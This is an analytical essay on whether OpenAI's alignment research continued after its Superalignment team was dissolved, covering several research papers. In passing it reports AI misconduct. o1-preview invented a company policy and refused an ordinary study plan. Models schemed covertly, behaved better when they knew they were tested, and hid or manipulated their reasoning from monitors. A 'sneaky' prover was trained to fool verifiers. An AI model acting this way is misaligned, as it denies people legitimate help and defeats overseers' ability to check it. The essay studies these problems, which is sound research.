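# OpenAI's alignment research after the Superalignment team as evidence that long-term safety work continued

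## The dissolution of the Superalignment team and the argument from later research

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Aligning a system means making it act on the intentions and values that its makers and users want it to follow. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Critics concluded that the company had abandoned long-term safety work, meaning research aimed at systems that people can no longer reliably check, rather than at the behavior of current products.

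One reply to critics who say OpenAI abandoned long-term safety work is that the company released or funded several pieces of alignment research around and after the team's dissolution. Presumably it would not have done so if it had given up on the subject. How far the reply succeeds depends on what "abandoned" means and how much of the research was already under way when the team ended.

### The team and its promises

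Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, led the Superalignment team. They set out its purpose in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. Developers at the time aligned their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Sutskever and Leike expected the method to fail for systems much smarter than the raters, and wrote that nobody yet had a way to control such a system.

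The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on large amounts of computing power, and have it help align successively stronger systems. To trust the first automated researcher, the team would need a training method that still worked on tasks people find hard to judge. It would rely partly on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate the output of other AI systems, and partly on studying how models carry over what they learn from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its methods caught them.

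OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. A footnote set a demanding standard for success, requiring evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI also pledged 20% of the compute (computing power) it had "secured to date", to be used over the same four years. The pledge was therefore a fixed amount, based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and would not grow with later purchases.

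OpenAI described the team as its "chief basic research bet" on the problem but added that "we expect many teams to contribute", so it could later argue that the effort had never been confined to the team. It also described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, drawing the distinction between long-term and product safety that its critics later used.

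### May 2024

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within days. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI (AI about as capable as a person in every area) "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike, by contrast, wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, a rival AI company (Fortune, 2024).

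In posts quoted at length in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He wanted much more of the company's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, and said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the years. He wrote that the research was getting harder and harder to do, but did not claim in these posts that it had stopped.

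OpenAI said the work would continue in another form. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported on 17 May that the company had told Bloomberg it was integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts" instead of keeping a separate unit. OpenAI also said that the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), which would place the start of the reorganisation before the resignations became public. About 25 people remained on the team, and OpenAI told them that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, so most of the people who had done the research were still employees when the team was disbanded.

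Sam Altman, the chief executive, first posted that Leike was right and that there was "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then published a longer statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprinted in full. They named scalable oversight among the hard problems still to solve, and promised to "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales". But most of the statement concerned testing, close feedback and learning from deployed models. Kahn read it as a shift from theoretical work on future systems to testing the models then in development. That reading is fair given the statement's emphasis, although the explicit promise about timescales counts against it.

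Later that month OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman and three other directors, to review the company's processes and safeguards over 90 days and advise the board. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as a new team with the Superalignment team's mandate. But reviewing safeguards and advising a board is different work from alignment research, so the committee's creation is little evidence either way about whether the research continued.

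### Three meanings of "abandoned"

According to a blunt version of the critics' case in Lawfare, the best explanation of the dissolution is that OpenAI "is no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". This could mean that the work stopped, that it lost priority, or that the promised programme ended. Answering each claim requires different evidence.

A single new piece of long-term safety work is enough to refute the claim that such work stopped at OpenAI. Even testimony from a critic of the company counts against that claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024 after losing trust in its leadership, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers more than the Superalignment team. But it describes a group that had shrunk by nearly half and was still large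 enough to write many papers.

Leike alleged that long-term safety work had lost priority, which is a claim about how much of OpenAI's staff, compute and executive attention it received compared with products and with the past. A new paper is poor evidence against this claim, since it shows that the work received some resources but not whether its share rose or fell.

The end of the promised programme is partly beyond dispute, because OpenAI dissolved the team at its centre. Whether OpenAI kept the compute pledge is contested (Kahn reported from half a dozen sources that the team never received anything close to 20%). The four-year goal has not formally expired, and part of the original plan has outlived the team. In September 2026, ten months before the deadline, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, listed an automated AI researcher to use on the alignment problem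 among the company's priorities in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Later publications cannot restore the team or supply missing compute, so the research record is mostly irrelevant to whether the promised programme ended.

A similar disagreement arose in 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that in July OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The next month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI flatly denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found no dispute about the arrangement, in which senior staff in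 existing teams were each responsible for one subject, such as biological or cyber risk. The two sides disagreed about whether to call it disbanding.

### The argument in four premises

Most of the material for the argument from later research comes from scattered statements by OpenAI's leaders. Altman and Brockman promised that research on different timescales would continue. Pachocki comes closest to making the argument. In his 2026 essay he wrote that OpenAI invests heavily in alignment methods, and that its concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". If he is right, a separate team was never the only place at OpenAI where alignment work could happen.

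1. Alignment research from OpenAI kept appearing after May 2024.
2. That research came from the organisation as it was after the dissolution.
3. It addressed the long-term problem of systems that people cannot reliably check.
4. Publication on this scale shows real commitment.

The conclusion is that OpenAI did not abandon long-term safety work.

Anyone can confirm premise 1. OpenAI's newsroom page, *Safety*, lists posts up to November 2026. Researchers then working at OpenAI also wrote informally on its *Alignment Research Blog*, so the output is not limited to formal papers.

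The argument needs premise 2 because research takes months to write up. If members of the old team finished their projects and then left, papers would keep appearing for a while after the programme had ended. OpenAI's account of the reorganisation implies the premise, since integrating the researchers into other teams only makes sense if they continue the research there.

Counting posts cannot establish premise 3. Recent entries under OpenAI's safety heading include a tool to track and stop AI workloads and new protections for teenagers. The protections may be valuable without having anything to do with superhuman systems. Pachocki asserts something like the premise when he distinguishes getting a model to pursue the goal in front of it from getting it to hold good values in unfamiliar situations. He says the second is what he means by the long-term importance of alignment research. Each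 paper has to be assessed individually to determine whether it falls into that second category.

Premise 4 is a reconstruction, since OpenAI's leaders do not cite the number of publications as proof of commitment in any of these statements. Without some such premise, however, the argument shows only that work existed. When US senators asked OpenAI in 2024 whether it would honour its pledge, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would still devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to NDTV. Computing resources are a more direct measure of commitment than a list of papers, but they are harder for outsiders to check.

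If true, the first three premises are enough to refute the claim that the work stopped. Only premise 4 is relevant to the claim that the work lost priority.

### How much a publication proves

A publication is evidence that the work continued only if it was more likely to appear in that case than if OpenAI had abandoned the work. The ratio of the two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the effect on a reader's opinion:

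odds after the publication = odds before × P(publication if work continued) ÷ P(publication if work abandoned)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about OpenAI. Suppose a paper was nearly finished when the team dissolved, and that it had a 0.9 probability of coming out if long-term safety work continued. If the company abandoned that work, the probability might still be 0.8, because little effort remains, the researchers want the credit, and a company under public criticism has a strong reason to let them publish. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so a reader who thought it 50% likely that the work continued should move to about 53%.

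Suppose the probability of a new line of research beginning after the dissolution is 0.8 if the work continued and 0.3 if it did not, since a new line needs people and compute assigned to it from scratch. The ratio is about 2.7, which raises the same reader's probability that the work continued from 50% to about 73%. Four nearly finished papers would have a combined ratio of only about 1.6, even if each counted as separate evidence. They would count for less than that, because whatever led the company to release one of them probably led it to release the others.

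If no new line of research had appeared, the reader's confidence that the work continued should have fallen from 50% to about 22%, because on the same numbers the probability of that outcome is 0.2 if the work continued and 0.7 if it did not. The absence of new research would therefore have hurt OpenAI's case somewhat more than its presence helps.

These ratios apply to the claim that the work stopped. They are smaller for the claim that it lost priority, because a large laboratory that had demoted long-term safety would probably still start some new projects. If that raises the 0.3 to 0.7, the ratio for a new line of research drops to about 1.1, no higher than the ratio for the leftover paper.

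Dates therefore matter a good deal. The reply usually cites six items:

- 14 December 2023, **before** the dissolution: OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.
- 14 December 2023, **before**: OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt.
- June 2024, after: the sparse autoencoder paper, on finding interpretable features inside a model.
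- July 2024, after: prover-verifier games, on training a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check.
- December 2024, after: deliberative alignment, on training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
- March 2025, after: the essay "How we think about safety and alignment".

The weak-to-strong paper was the team's first, as Burns (2023) said in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, days before the paper's release. The paper and the grants programme appeared five months before the dissolution, so they were about equally likely whether or not OpenAI continued the work afterwards, and their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The June and July papers came out so soon after the dissolution that they could easily have been nearly finished by then, like the work in the first example. How much they count as evidence of continuation depends on who wrote them and when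 the research began.

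## Research the Superalignment team made itself

Superalignment staff wrote the three papers that OpenAI released between December 2023 and July 2024, and the grants programme was part of the same project. Jan Leike is an author of all three papers. Leo Gao and Jeff Wu, two of the ten primary authors of the weak-to-strong paper, went on to the sparse autoencoder paper, while Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Yining Chen, also primary authors, led the one on prover-verifier games. All four items deal with systems that people cannot reliably check, so they suit premise 3 well and best match the research that critics say OpenAI gave up. But they are weak evidence that OpenAI continued that research, because premise 2 requires it to have come from OpenAI as it was after the dissolution.

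### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

People supervising a superhuman model would be less capable than it is. No such model existed in 2023, so OpenAI's researchers used a small language model in place of the person and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong, and they trained the large model, called the student, on all of them. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find the best it could do on the task, and called that result the ceiling.

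The student might simply have learned to copy its supervisor, errors and all. The researchers hoped for something better because a large model already knows a good deal about most tasks from its earlier training on text. The weak labels would then only have to indicate which task to perform. To measure how far this happened, they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

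Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 would mean the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 would mean it reached the ceiling despite the errors in the labels.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. The researchers then added a term to the training objective, the confidence loss, that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the widest gap they tested, this raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.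 The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small.

The method did much worse at training reward models, the task closest to real alignment work. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on it. When OpenAI's researchers trained reward models on ChatGPT preference data with weak labels, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Further training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points. They reached 30% to 40% only by also stopping training when the student scored best against the correct answers, which is impossible if those answers are unknown. They concluded that human feedback alone will probably scale poorly to superhuman models, so the paper is better evidence that the problem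 is real than that OpenAI was close to solving it.

The researchers also named two ways in which the experiment may be easier than the problem it stands for. First, large models were rather bad at copying small models' mistakes, and the larger the student, the fewer of its supervisor's errors it reproduced. Future models trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including where the person is wrong, so they may copy a human supervisor's errors much more easily. Second, the results may reflect leakage from pretraining. GPT-4 had been trained on a vast amount of text by people who could do the test tasks, so weak labels may have been enough to bring out abilities it had already seen demonstrated. A superhuman model will have no human-written examples of superhuman performance to learn from. A small experiment with image models partly addressed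 this second concern, because a student pretrained without labels still performed much better than the older model supervising it.

According to a note on its first page, the paper was a joint project of the "Superalignment Generalization team". Its authorship does not connect it to the organisation that followed the Superalignment team's dissolution.

### Grants to outside researchers

OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants on the same day, aiming to bring new people into the field. It offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers, and did not require experience in alignment. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI most wanted to fund subjects close to the team's own, including weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability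 (the study of what goes on inside a model) and scalable oversight.

OpenAI attached light conditions to the grants. In its advice to applicants, it asked recipients for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end of the grant. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI had promised answers within four weeks. On that schedule, it would have chosen the recipients by mid-March, two months before it dissolved the team.

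OpenAI decided to fund the recipients' work before it dissolved the Superalignment team. A student who won a fellowship that spring could easily have published in 2025, and the paper would look like alignment research that OpenAI supported after the team had gone. At most, it would show that OpenAI honoured an award it had already made.

A second round of the fellowship would have been much better evidence that long-term safety work continued. OpenAI had written that it hoped to continue the fellowship if the first year went well, but no second round under the Superalignment name seems to have followed. By 2026 OpenAI was supporting outside researchers through a pilot with a different name, which The Next Web covered in *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

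It is also unclear how much of the $10 million came from OpenAI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Eric Schmidt's side, but gave no source. If that is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

### Finding features inside GPT-4

The team's original plan included searching inside models for warning signs. This is hard because a language model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each step, does not divide neatly into concepts. A single number may respond to many unrelated things, and nearly all the numbers are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network trained to represent this activity as a short list of recognisable features.

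Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version called TopK. It takes the model's activity at one layer, a vector x, and computes a score for each of a very large number of possible features, which they call latents. It keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero. From those few survivors it then tries to rebuild the original vector:

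z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z is the list of latents, x̂ is the reconstruction, and W_enc, W_dec and b are learned in training by reducing the squared difference between x and x̂. Because only k latents can be active at a time, the autoencoder reconstructs x most accurately if each one captures something that recurs in the model's activity, which a person may be able to recognise. One latent found in GPT-4 responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

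Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed autoencoders with a fixed k in 2013, but the sparse autoencoders later trained on language models mostly used a penalty to discourage activity. Researchers had to tune the penalty, and it pushed useful values towards zero. TopK avoids both problems. Large autoencoders also tend to develop many dead latents, which stop responding to any input and waste computing power. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in some of the tests that Gao and colleagues ran. They reduced this share by starting the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and by adding a training term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents, of which only 7% were dead, and learned from 40 billion tokens (word fragments) of GPT-4 activity.

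Gao and colleagues measured how much the autoencoder had missed by running GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activity. It then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with wiping out the layer altogether. Wiping out the layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They were right to prefer the comparison with compute, although it makes their result look weaker.

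OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper on 6 June, described the limits of the work. Many of the features had no clear pattern, and OpenAI had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. A full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features, and it still wouldn't show how the model computes those features or what it does with them afterwards. The team had built a better tool for studying models but had not yet used it to make a model safer.

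According to a note on the paper's first page, the "Superalignment Interpretability team" conducted the project. The acknowledgements thank Leike and Ilya Sutskever for leading the team and creating the environment that made the work possible. On the day the paper was released, Willison pointed out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that Sutskever and Leike, two of its nine authors, had left OpenAI within the past month. Their departure probably deprived the project of little hands-on research, since the statement of contributions credits them with managing and leading the team and credits others with the experiments.

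### Solutions that a weaker model can check

If people cannot follow how a model reached an answer, they have to take the answer on trust. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that ordinary training can make a model's solutions harder to follow. When they rewarded a model only for getting school mathematics problems right, it became much better at them, but its written solutions grew longer because it worked each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people checking these solutions under a time limit made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model.

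The remedy was a game between two models, an idea that Kirchner and colleagues took from earlier academic work. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover is instructed to play one of two roles. In both, it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but these should be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role.

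Training alternates between the two models. The researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. Then they train the prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning. In the version that worked best, they take the verifier's score for a solution and subtract the average score for the same problem and role, which leaves a number V′:

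- if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), the reward is V′
- if V′ is above zero and the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −V′
- if V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1, whatever the solution.

So a sneaky prover gets a reward of 0.8 for a wrong answer that scores 0.8 above average, and -0.8 for a right answer with the same score. Tricks that worked in one round went into the verifier's next set of examples, so the sneaky prover had to find new ones, which took longer and longer as the rounds went on. The helpful prover learned to write answers that could be checked by a weak verifier that was becoming harder to fool.

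The size of the verifier mattered. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. This is a limitation if the verifier is supposed to stand in for people, since nobody knows in advance how wide the gap between people and a superhuman model will be.

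The main human test supports the central claim. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid checkers 45 seconds per problem and collected 15,983 judgements. As training went on, the checkers became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as they had judged the untrained prover's, which were easy to follow but more often wrong. However, the helpful prover's own accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

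They also reported that people found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds, but the evidence is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten checkers, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed, but the abstract states the finding without that warning.

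A larger difficulty for long-term use is that the method needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Such answers are missing when people can no longer check a system's work. The researchers hoped that a model trained to write legible solutions to checkable problems would also write them for other problems, but they trained on a single set of fairly easy problems and did not test this. The legibility tax may be easier to reduce. The researchers suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to make its solution legible, and training another to rewrite the solution for a reader. In 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* took up the same idea with a separate "translator" model.

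The paper's first-page notes credit the "Superalignment Games team" and mark three of the six authors, Harri Edwards, Yuri Burda and Leike, with "Work done while at OpenAI". These three had therefore left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared in July.

### Finishing what the team had started

A defender of OpenAI can accept all of this and still point out that the company did not have to finish the two 2024 papers. It had just dissolved the team, both leaders had left, and it could have moved the remaining researchers to product work immediately.

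The papers contain some evidence that the work continued after the team was dissolved. Gao and colleagues thank David Farhi for supporting their work after Leike and Sutskever left, so someone at OpenAI took responsibility for the project. They cite web pages they consulted on 21 and 24 May, in the week after news of the dissolution, and the prover-verifier paper cites one from 29 May. In July Kirchner, still an OpenAI researcher, described that paper in VentureBeat's *OpenAI used a game to help AI models explain themselves better* (2024) as "fresh research that we just wrapped up". This fits OpenAI's account that it was moving the researchers within the company, and it rules out the crudest version of the charge, that the work stopped when the team did.

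Very little of the autoencoder research was probably left to do when the team was dissolved, since the paper came out about three weeks later and training on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activity could not have been left to the last minute. More of the prover-verifier research may have remained. The prover's instructions are dated 5 February 2024, which suggests that the experiments were under way by then, but the main study with 75 checkers came after a month-long pilot and may have run into the summer.

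Any company under criticism has reasons to release nearly finished work, and OpenAI also had a competitive one. Willison noted that Anthropic had announced a similar result on its own model a few weeks before the autoencoder paper. Withholding the paper would have left Anthropic unchallenged in this area. A company that had quietly lost interest would very likely have released both papers too, so their likelihood ratio is only a little above 1.

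OpenAI's stated plans for the research are a better test of whether long-term safety work continued than the research's release, because only the organisation that existed after May 2024 could act on those plans. In June, OpenAI wrote that it planned to test the new features in its frontier models and hoped to use them to monitor and steer behaviour. Kirchner told VentureBeat that the researchers were "very excited about where to take it from here".

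## Research begun after the dissolution and whether it is long-term work

OpenAI did follow up its interpretability plans, but with a different method. Eighteen months after the dissolution, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models to be understandable from the start, whereas the autoencoder paper had used a second network to interpret a finished model. Leo Gao was also first author of the autoencoder paper, and he and his coauthor Bowen Baker had both worked on the weak-to-strong paper. The 2025 paper lists OpenAI as the affiliation of all six authors. A project that appeared so late is unlikely to have been left over from the old team, so it supports premise 2 much better than the papers of summer 2024 do. It also fits premise 3, because people who can no longer judge a system's answers will need some other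 way to find out what it is doing.

Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that each neuron connects to many others, and a single concept can involve many neurons at once. Gao and colleagues trained models with most of these connections removed. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections) and changed the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. They then gave the models 20 small tasks in the programming language Python, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could without letting performance fall below a set level. The remaining part, called the circuit, had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuit in a dense model of similar ability.

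The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, few enough for a person to follow. One neuron detects the opening mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that type to the end. A second circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers correctly predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause errors, and longer lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

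The method is still far from use on frontier models. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train, and the researchers struggled to grow them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They had only preliminary results from "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an existing dense one. But outside researchers have taken up the work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a person can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time.

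### Reading a model's reasoning

The prover-verifier paper had made a model's solutions easier to check by training it to write legibly. OpenAI's later research had a similar aim but left the model's reasoning alone. In September 2024 the company released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Pachocki explained in his 2026 essay that if training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to keep misaligned aims out of its reasoning, so an observer may be able to find them there. He wrote that OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable, and secondarily to stop others from copying the model.

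In the system card for o1, the safety document that accompanied the finished model, OpenAI (2024) described an early trial in which GPT-4o read o1-preview's reasoning and answers on about 100,000 artificial prompts and flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. In about half of those cases, o1-preview had invented a company policy and then withheld information to comply with it. For example, it refused to write a study plan for a university applicant because it had concluded that this would be cheating. GPT-4o was 92% accurate on a small set of known examples, too few to tell how much deception it missed.

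*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI and several rival organisations, called this kind of monitoring a fragile opportunity. It asked which kinds of training make reasoning less informative, and whether models would conceal their reasoning once they knew it was being read. Even if neither happens, some new designs could close off the opportunity, since a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words leaves much less to read.

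*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, published by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues in March 2026, tested whether models could disguise their reasoning if they tried. Baker was again a co-author. The researchers asked models to solve problems while obeying a rule about how to think, such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". The models followed such rules much less reliably in their reasoning than in their final answers. OpenAI considered the result reassuring and titled its own post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. It also committed to tracking the measure in new models, starting with GPT-5.4.

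But six months later Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter even without writing their reasoning down. They also increasingly mixed reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it was no longer easy to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

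This research addresses the long-term problem directly, because observers need it most when a model's actions are too complex to judge on their own. The decline that Pachocki described is bad news for the method, but the evaluations that revealed the decline are evidence that OpenAI kept working on the method.

### Weak supervision and the automated researcher

OpenAI does not appear to have published a direct successor to the weak-to-strong paper. The closest work is that of its Alignment Oversight team. OpenAI says in a job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, that the team studies how people can supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems. The team also builds tools that OpenAI already uses to review code and monitor the actions of its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The team's long-term question is close to the one behind weak-to-strong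 training, but the evidence here is a job advertisement rather than a research result.

OpenAI's 2025 essay on safety hints at a different approach from "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", which assumed a weak supervisor. Among the ways to improve alignment by using more compute, the essay lists keeping a favourable balance between the strength of the training signal and that of the model in training, which would mean keeping the supervisor strong.

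The automated AI researcher that OpenAI now wants to build is a clearer successor to the old team's plan for an automated alignment researcher. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was not putting additional focus on mathematics research because it felt more urgency about automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors. A critic could argue that not all of this is safety work, because an automated researcher can help build more capable models as readily as it can help align them. The automated researcher is also unfinished. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than half of the tasks its agents completed in four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in at least once.

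### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment, the method that OpenAI published in December 2024, did not grow out of any of the old team's lines. It addresses a weakness in how developers usually teach safety rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model never sees the rules themselves and has to infer them from the ratings. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text of the rules directly:

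1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model prompts together with the written safety policy for the subject. The model produces a chain of thought that cites the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, the judge, also has the policy and filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers that are left. The model therefore has to learn what the policy says and how to apply it.
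4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts and the judge scores the answers against the policy.

In one example, a user asked in a simple letter-substitution code how to pay for a pornographic website so that the police couldn't trace the payment. o1 decoded the message, recognised the code as a trick, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

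The early results were good. OpenAI reported that o1 avoided unsafe answers to 92% of difficult requests, against 71.3% for GPT-4o. It also answered 94% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, against 92.4% for GPT-4o. Improvement on both measures was notable because models often become safer by refusing more requests of every kind. o1 also did far better on StrongREJECT, an academic test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules), even when OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of the attacks. But these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 had time to reason before answering and GPT-4o did not. On the first two tests, the finished o1 scored slightly below its preview version.

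Only one of the paper's fifteen authors, Manas Joglekar, had also worked on the weak-to-strong paper, so authorship connects it only loosely to the Superalignment team. The paper's date also supports OpenAI's case less than it seems to, because the research may well have begun before the dissolution. OpenAI used the method on its o-series models and released the first of them only four months after the team was dissolved.

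Whether this was long-term work is also debatable. The method needs no human ratings of answers, which removes one of the limits that worried Sutskever and Leike. But the judge still has to recognise a bad answer. That is fairly easy when the question is whether a reply helps someone to evade the police, but could be very hard when a superhuman system proposes a plan that neither people nor the judge understand. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, called the method an important transition and accepted the results on what models say, but he was worried about a different part of the problem. The blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* was more favourable. After joking about the fates of OpenAI's first eight alignment teams, it said the ninth was "still there and doing good work".

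### Later tests of the method

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, brought the method closer to the long-term problem by using it against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert action before acting. On tests unlike the training examples, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*.

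Both rates fell about thirtyfold, but the models often noticed that they were being tested. The researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced scheming, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models knew about the test. The test results alone cannot show how much of it would remain when a model believes that nobody is watching, the situation that matters most for a system people cannot check. The researchers learned of the problem by reading the models' chains of thought, but even those were not fully reliable, because the models sometimes used odd private vocabulary and their actions did not always match their stated reasoning.

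Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found another weakness in deliberative alignment. They used the method to train six smaller models, with seven reasoning models as teachers, then attacked the smaller models with three sets of jailbreaks. The trained models' internal activity was closer to that of the original models during unsafe answers than during safe ones. The training had apparently added a way of reasoning about safety without fully replacing the older behaviour.

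The trained models were also inconsistent. For many of the prompts on which they failed, more than half of eight further attempts were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang used this inconsistency in a partial remedy, drawing eight answers and choosing the one whose internal activity was least like the original model's. This cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the set. They describe the loss of general ability as minimal, although scores fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a test of general knowledge. The experiment used only open models, and the largest of the six students had 14 billion parameters, so the result suggests a weakness to look for in OpenAI's models without measuring it in them.

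### The case for learning from current systems

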